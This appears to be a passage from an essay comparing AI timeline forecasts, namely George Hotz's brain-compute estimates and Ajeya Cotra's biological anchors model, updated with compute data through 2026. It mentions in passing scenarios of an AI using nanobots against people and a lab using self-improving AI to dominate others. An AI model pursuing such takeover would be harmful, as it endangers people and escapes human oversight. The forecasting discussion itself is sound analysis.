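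The disagreement is partly about what to count. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to the blogger Jacob Cannell, quotes his objection that a synapse does an analogue multiplication, which needs far more energy than flipping a binary switch, and that most of the energy goes to moving signals around. Counting many bits per operation brings the brain nearer the limit, but it does the same for chips. A rack of A100s uses about 500 million times the one-bit energy limit per operation, so Hotz's range for silicon presumably refers to single transistors switching.

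Even if Hotz is right about the brain, the rise of machines won't necessarily be slow. The rack uses 1,500 times as much power as a brain, so chips could double in efficiency more than ten times before they matched the brain's. The limit also doesn't cap the number of machines. Eight billion brains use 160 gigawatts, about 5% of the world's electricity, and computers as efficient as brains could match humanity using the same amount of power.

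Hotz's other reason is that search is hard. He thinks a superintelligence could not crack AES, a standard encryption method, and that many other problems are similar, such as designing "diamond nanobots" at the first attempt. Yudkowsky has described an AI using these microscopic machines against people. Hotz is right about AES. Its shortest keys have 128 bits, and one Humanity of compute, testing one key with every operation, would need about 67,000 years to try them all.

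But the designers of AES worked to remove any pattern that could shorten the search, and most problems in nature have patterns. In the debate, Hotz pointed out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, had learned from measured structures rather than reasoning from first principles. Yudkowsky answered that it needed only existing data and no new experiments. He kept asking why nanobots in particular should be a hard search problem, and Hotz never gave much of a reason. Yudkowsky also said that his argument didn't need nanobots.

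Yudkowsky mostly declined to argue with Hotz about timing. He expected general AI within their lifetimes but thought it much easier to know where AI was heading than when it would get there. Hotz had come to argue against a "foom", an explosion of self-improvement within ten years. He thought the date mattered because a slow rise would leave time to solve alignment, and because politicians would not act without a date. Yudkowsky replied that a large enough gap between machines and people would be fatal however fast it opened, and that the researchers he had seen working on alignment would not solve it in the time available.

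Hotz said there would be no superintelligence within ten years, but also that AI might surpass people at every task in that time and that he would not be surprised if it took 50 years. A viewer complained in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he treated an unknown date as if it were a distant one. The next day's calculation gave a reason for thinking the date was distant, which can be tested directly against installed computing power.

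### The doublings since 2023

By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100, runs at about one petaflop, so the total is about 15 zettaflops, or 750,000 people of compute at Hotz's 20 petaflops per person. Cuofano (2026), in *The State of AI Compute*, gives a higher total of 21.3 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025.

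Fifteen zettaflops is already more than seven times Hotz's August 2023 estimate for all the machines on Earth. Almost three of his 16 doublings had happened in under two and a half years, whereas he had expected three to take twelve years. The comparison makes his forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, because he counted every kind of computer and Epoch AI counts only AI chips.

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the doubling time as six to eight months. Projecting this growth backwards puts the total capacity of AI chips at a little under 1 zettaflop in August 2023. Hotz's estimate of 2 zettaflops for all machines was therefore reasonable, but he got the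 growth rate wrong.

Growth has slowed a little since. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled about every nine months, after a surge in 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) still gave the nine-month figure in *The Epoch Brief* in November. If sales keep growing at that rate, the installed total will eventually grow at the same rate, so nine months is the better guide to the next few years.

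Starting from 15 zettaflops, AI chips would need 13.4 more doublings to match humanity's computing power. They would reach that point in 2036 if each doubling takes nine months, or in 2033 if each takes seven. The next table shows how these dates and Hotz's change if the brain figure is ten times too high or too low. It uses unrounded numbers of doublings.

| Calculation | Doubling time | Brain = 2 petaflops | Brain = 20 petaflops | Brain = 200 petaflops |
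|---|---|---|---|---|
| One desktop, from April 2023 | 2 years | 2033 | 2040 | 2047 |
| All machines, from August 2023 | 4 years | 2075 | 2088 | 2102 |
| AI chips, from January 2026 | 9 months | 2033 | 2036 | 2038 |
| AI chips, from January 2026 | 7 months | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 |

A tenfold error in the brain figure equals 3.3 doublings. It would move Hotz's August forecast by 13 years, the nine-month version by two and a half, and every date on the ladder by six to seven. The doubling time matters far more, since cutting it from four years to nine months brings parity forward by half a century, more than a thousandfold error in the brain figure would.

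Computing power is unlikely to double 13 more times at this pace without large gains in efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 gigawatts. At the same efficiency, a Humanity would need about 107,000 gigawatts, 30 times the world's present electricity supply. Hotz was wrong about the growth rate of the past three years, but limits on power and factory capacity could still slow growth well before 2036.

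Operations per second may also understate what the machines can do. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described an Epoch AI report that estimated nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes cheap models. That number equals a quarter of the human population, whereas the January total of 750,000 people of compute is less than a ten-thousandth of it.

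### AI in late 2026 and Hotz's changing view

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks. By Hotz's measure, a desktop still has about 1% of a person of compute, and tiny corp's $65,000 green v2 has about 15%.

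In June 2023, Hotz said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for George Hotz*) that even a "GPT-12" would not be general AI. He argued that training a model only to predict text makes it mediocre, because most text is mediocre, and that general AI would probably need reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, in "fancy environments". Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, which is in line with his argument.

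Hotz was still sceptical of AI programmers in September 2025. In his post *AI Coding*, which djcas9 shared on a forum, he wrote that the best model of a programming AI is a compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a machine can run. In May 2026 he wrote that models could not program, and in July he conceded that this was "a little harsh". By then he was getting some benefit from coding agents and loved the progress, as he explained in *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (geohot, 2026). He objected to hype about a closing window of opportunity or AI suddenly taking over the universe. He credited AI's advance mostly to Moore's law and general progress in computing, and hardly at all to the leading labs.

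That month he also gave a new reason to expect a slow rise, arguing in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) that physical supply chains limit the pace of progress and that more intelligence would barely speed them up. A chip takes three months to make, with hardly any human involvement, and a boat from China takes three weeks. This argument is stronger than the one from the Landauer limit, and it does not depend on any estimate of the brain's computing power. But it applies much less to improving the software on existing machines than to building new ones.

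By November Hotz was more worried about software. In *My Empire of Dirt*, geohot (2026) feared that a lab would use self-improving AI to try to dominate everyone else. He thought the takeoff would be too slow to prevent a world war over it, but did not expect humanity to die out. Two weeks later, in *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, geohot (2026) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra often beats him on small blocks of code, and that a Google model writes better programs for graphics chips than he can. He had planned to build a powerful search for such programs into tinygrad, but now thinks a language model can do this instead. This is a considerable concession, because he had argued that search would hold machines back.

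Earlier in the year he had expected current methods to level off, an expectation he also called "dumb". He now takes AI safety more seriously and sees great potential in better software for existing hardware. He would support a pause if one could happen without centralising power.

Hotz does not mention 2038 in any of these four posts from 2026. The closest he comes to a new date is saying that, if all goes well, he will own a local model "clearly smarter than me in a year or two", which means 2027 or 2028. One model surpassing one programmer is a much smaller event than a singularity, so the two predictions are compatible. But by his first calculation, a desktop won't have the power of one brain until 2040. Unless he means to run the model on a full rack of chips, he now expects a machine with a fraction of a person of compute to be smarter than he is.

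## How Hotz's method compares with Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

Hotz bases his dates on the computing power of finished machines and leaves out what it takes to train them. Ajeya Cotra started with the training requirements. She was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Carlsmith wrote his study of the brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation asked her when human-level AI would arrive.

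In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) addressed the narrower question of when a single project could first afford to train a transformative model. She meant one AI model that, with many copies running, would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Hotz's "person of compute" could help count those copies, but only after somebody has trained the model.

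### The computation needed for training

Cotra first estimated the computing power needed to run the finished model. Like Carlsmith, she took 10^15 FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain. She multiplied it by ten to allow for 2020 designs that were cruder than the brain's. The result, 10^16 FLOP/s to run at human speed, is half a person of compute, so she and Hotz nearly agree on how much computing power the machine needs.

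To get from that speed to a training total, she needed to know how much experience the model must have. Networks with more parameters need more training examples, and she expected about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Her formula multiplies three quantities:

- the FLOP the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person can process in a second
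- the length of one training example in subjective seconds, which she called the effective horizon
- the number of examples, which grows with the number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.8, so that ten times the parameters need about six times the examples

The effective horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, this takes very little experience. A model that must master new skills over several months may need months of experience per example. Cotra called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one second to several years plausible. She therefore made three estimates, with short, medium and long horizons. The medium horizon has a median of 8.8 hours, and her training total for it implies roughly 10^14 examples, or 100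 billion years of experience.

Her other three anchors start from different biological quantities. The genome anchor keeps the brain-like speed and the long horizon but assumes a model with only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain does while growing up. The evolution anchor adds up all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with the 10,000 FLOP/s of a small worm, over 10^16 seconds.

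The table shows her medians for 2020 methods and the weight she put on each anchor. The last column converts the medians into the time training would take with one Humanity of compute, Hotz's figure for all human brains together.

| Anchor | Median training total (FLOP) | Weight | Time for one Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 1 minute |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 17 hours |
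| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 7 months |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 6 years |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 20,000 years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 20 million years |

Cotra gave the remaining 10% to the chance that training takes even more computation than the evolution anchor. In that case she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century.

Cotra also gave no probability to totals below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the run that produced DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar, and reduced the probability of totals up to 10^27. She argued that if so little computation were enough, some company would have trained a transformative model already. This adjustment raised the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28.

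### From a training total to a date

Cotra used three trends to turn these totals into dates. According to Epoch AI's guide to the model, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She capped the total improvement for each anchor, at a factor of 1,000 for the medium horizon. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and to level off after falling about a millionfold. She also expected spending on the largest training run to start at $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. One critic, in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, thought the starting figure too high.

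Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. By 2040, in her forecast, the price halves six times and spending on the largest project grows to about $180 billion, enough to buy about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Better algorithms bring the short-horizon median well below that amount by then, but they lower the medium-horizon median to 3 × 10^31 FLOP at best, which is six times what the project can afford. Her probability that transformative AI will be affordable by 2040 is the weighted share of all her estimates that fall below what the project can pay for.

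Repeating this for every year gave her about an 8% chance that training would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The model's median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Someone would still have to do the training once it became affordable.

Two years later, she moved her median forecast for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had progressed faster than she expected, she had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative", and she thought short-horizon training more likely to be enough. Oddly, the new numbers imply that if transformative AI has not arrived by 2040, it has only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years.

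In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research and a 5% chance that it would outperform the top human experts, both for that year alone. By the next month Cotra, then at METR, had called her January forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), on the same blog.

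### A lifetime at 20 petaflops

Hotz's figure can be used directly in the lifetime anchor. One person of compute running for 30 years performs 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4's training took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which by Hotz's estimate is about as much computation as a brain performs in its first 33 years.

Cotra's estimate of the computation in a human lifetime is lower than Hotz's because she assumes the brain performs fewer operations per second. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a billion seconds, or 32 years, comes to 10^24 FLOP. Google's PaLM passed that in 2022 with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but Cotra did not expect a model to be transformative at that level. She multiplied her estimate by a thousand, and doing the same to Hotz's would raise it to 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP.

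Later training runs used far more computation than a single lifetime. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 26 of Hotz's lifetimes. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* cites Epoch AI's figure of 3.6-fold annual growth in training computation. At that pace, the largest runs of 2026 would use between 1 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 50 to 100 lifetimes. Cotra's lifetime median was about the same before she adjusted it upwards.

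The training run that first used more computation than a human brain does in a lifetime produced a very useful model but not a transformative one, and larger runs since then have not produced a transformative model either. Cotra associated transformative AI with the world economy growing by about 30% a year instead of 3%, and nothing like that has happened.

Part of the explanation is that developers divide the computation very differently from a growing brain. Cotra calculated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, learned from 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. But its network was tiny compared with a brain. With 175 billion parameters, it needs only about a trillion FLOP/s to run at reading speed, or 1/20,000 of a person of compute.

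A baby also starts with abilities that evolution supplied, such as an intuitive grasp of faces and physical objects, and a total for one lifetime leaves out the computation that went into evolving them. Cotra also compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, and found that the inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. She thought the computation for running a brain was more like energy use, and the computation for training one was more like the cost of making something.

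### Running machines and training them

If a developer trains a model with 10^31 FLOP in a year, the same computers can then run about 32 million copies of it at 10^16 FLOP/s each. By Hotz's measure, these computers equal 16 million people both before and after training, although the model does not exist until training ends. His totals therefore rise smoothly, while the useful workforce can appear within a year.

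Hotz's 2023 calculations have no term for software, while Cotra included a separate rate of improvement for algorithms. That estimate turned out to be her least accurate input, but readers could see it and change it.

Hotz and Cotra also treat spending differently. Each machine on Hotz's ladder keeps the same budget for decades and improves only because computation gets cheaper. In Cotra's model, the budget grows about as fast as the price of computation falls, and it reaches $100 billion, Hotz's price for the space station, in 2038.

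Hotz used one figure for the brain and gave single dates. Cotra's medians cover 13 orders of magnitude, each with a wide range around it, but she used single values for price trends and algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought this made the model overconfident. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* adapts the same framework with different inputs and gives a much earlier median date of 2036, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 75% chance by 2052.

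### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hotz's opponent in the 2023 debate, thought the whole approach was wrong. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) criticizes it through a dialogue with imaginary versions of earlier forecasters. In it, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimates in 1988 that a brain performs 10^13 operations per second and predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Supercomputers had passed that speed by 2002, but human-level AI did not follow.

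Yudkowsky argued that when AI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes given that knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate only the first. A brain shows how much computing power evolution's design uses, but human engineers may build something quite different. He compared the method to predicting that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because that is what a brain uses.

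He also expected good designers to need less computation than the brain. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times per second, so the brain has to work in parallel, while a chip performs billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is not always possible, because some steps depend on the result of the previous one.

Several people thought Yudkowsky's essay treated Moravec unfairly. In the comments, Paul Christiano quoted Moravec as expecting brain-level hardware for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030, and interpreted his forecast for AI's effects as covering roughly that whole period. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, found that Moravec predicted in his 1988 book that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, which means by 2038, the year Hotz gives for the singularity.

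Carl Shulman defended the attention to computing power. He thought it accounted for more of the progress in AI than growth in the number of people working on it, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the workforce by only a few. Christiano used chess to compare hardware with algorithms. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation, whereas modern hardware would have made the winner's computation more than 1,000 times cheaper. At the 2015 level of play, algorithms mattered more, because the old programs could barely reach that level on any hardware. Vanessa Kosoy made the same objection more generally, asking whether any amount of computing power would let the chatbots of the 1960s compete with GPT-3. The chess results support both sides, because hardware explains much of the progress possible with a given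 method but not the arrival of methods that can use more hardware.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that the essay mostly attacks assumptions that Cotra never made. On his blog, Cold Takes, he defended her framework as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. If training a large model by brute force would work by a certain year, a cleverer method could only bring AI sooner. But on Cotra's trends, the safest upper bound, the evolution anchor, isn't reached until around 2100, so it rules out little. The tighter bounds depend on horizons and scaling laws that nobody had tested at that size.

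Another defence is that the model makes disagreements explicit. Anyone who believes data is the bottleneck, for example, can enter a higher training requirement and a slower improvement. Cotra released her work in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she warned that many inputs were still in flux and a reader compared her framework to a climate model. Kokotajlo recalls entering his own numbers and getting a median of about 2030. Critics have asked what the biology contributes if the same spreadsheet gives 2030 or 2050 depending on the user's intuition. Kokotajlo answers that working with the model changed his intuition.

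Much of Yudkowsky's objection also applies to Hotz, in some ways more strongly. Hotz extrapolates only the first of the three quantities and treats 20 petaflops as a settled value for the third. If engineers can build minds that need less computation than a brain, all his dates are too late. The complaints about horizons and evolution don't apply to him, because he never estimates training. His argument is also stronger when he counts copies of an existing model, such as a million Claudes on a zettaflop, because he can then measure the computation per copy and needs the brain figure only to convert it into people.

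### Which of Cotra's inputs were wrong

By February 2026, Astral Codex Ten no longer considered Cotra's median in the 2050s plausible, and attributed the error mostly to her forecast of algorithmic progress. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices had been close. Spending $1 billion at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar gives 4 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest training run of 2025, within 25% of the estimate for Grok 4. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200%, which means efficiency triples each year.

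Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition. In it, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012, halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress than this because she expected a transformative task to be harder to improve on than a simple benchmark. Later research suggested that efficiency instead improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy gains. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

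Cotra's inputs had "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) growing 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's model, a 2023 extension of Cotra's that allows for AI speeding up its own development. This moved the median forecast from 2043 to 2030.

A rough calculation with Cotra's medium-horizon anchor also gives 2030. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020, the requirement falls from 3 × 10^34 to about 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP by 2025, or 250,000 times the size of the Grok 4 run. Effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year would close that gap in a little over five years, but algorithms would then have to be more than 70,000 times as efficient as in 2020. Cotra capped the improvement for this anchor at a thousandfold. If that ceiling holds, the requirement stops falling at 3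 × 10^31 FLOP, and on her price and spending trends no project can afford that until about 2044. Correcting the rate of progress therefore brings this anchor forward to 2030 only if her ceiling is also wrong, and six years of data are not enough to tell whether it is.

Astral Codex Ten also used METR's results to judge the horizons. It ruled out the shortest horizon because models could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and it considered horizons of years unnecessary because teams can divide most projects into shorter tasks. That leaves the medium horizon, on which Cotra had put the most weight. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because METR measures the length of task a model can finish, while Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in one training example, and a model may learn to do long tasks from short examples.

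The post found Yudkowsky's objection partly right. The new paradigm he thought might overturn the calculation had not appeared, and progress had stayed smooth enough to measure in effective compute. But he had also argued that AI would come before 2050, because researchers would look for a better method if the current one was slow. The post agreed with him about the shorter timeline but attributed it to faster progress with the existing method. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that Cotra's result depended almost entirely on Moore's law continuing. He mentioned only in passing that her evidence on algorithms was thin, but this weakness turned out to matter more.
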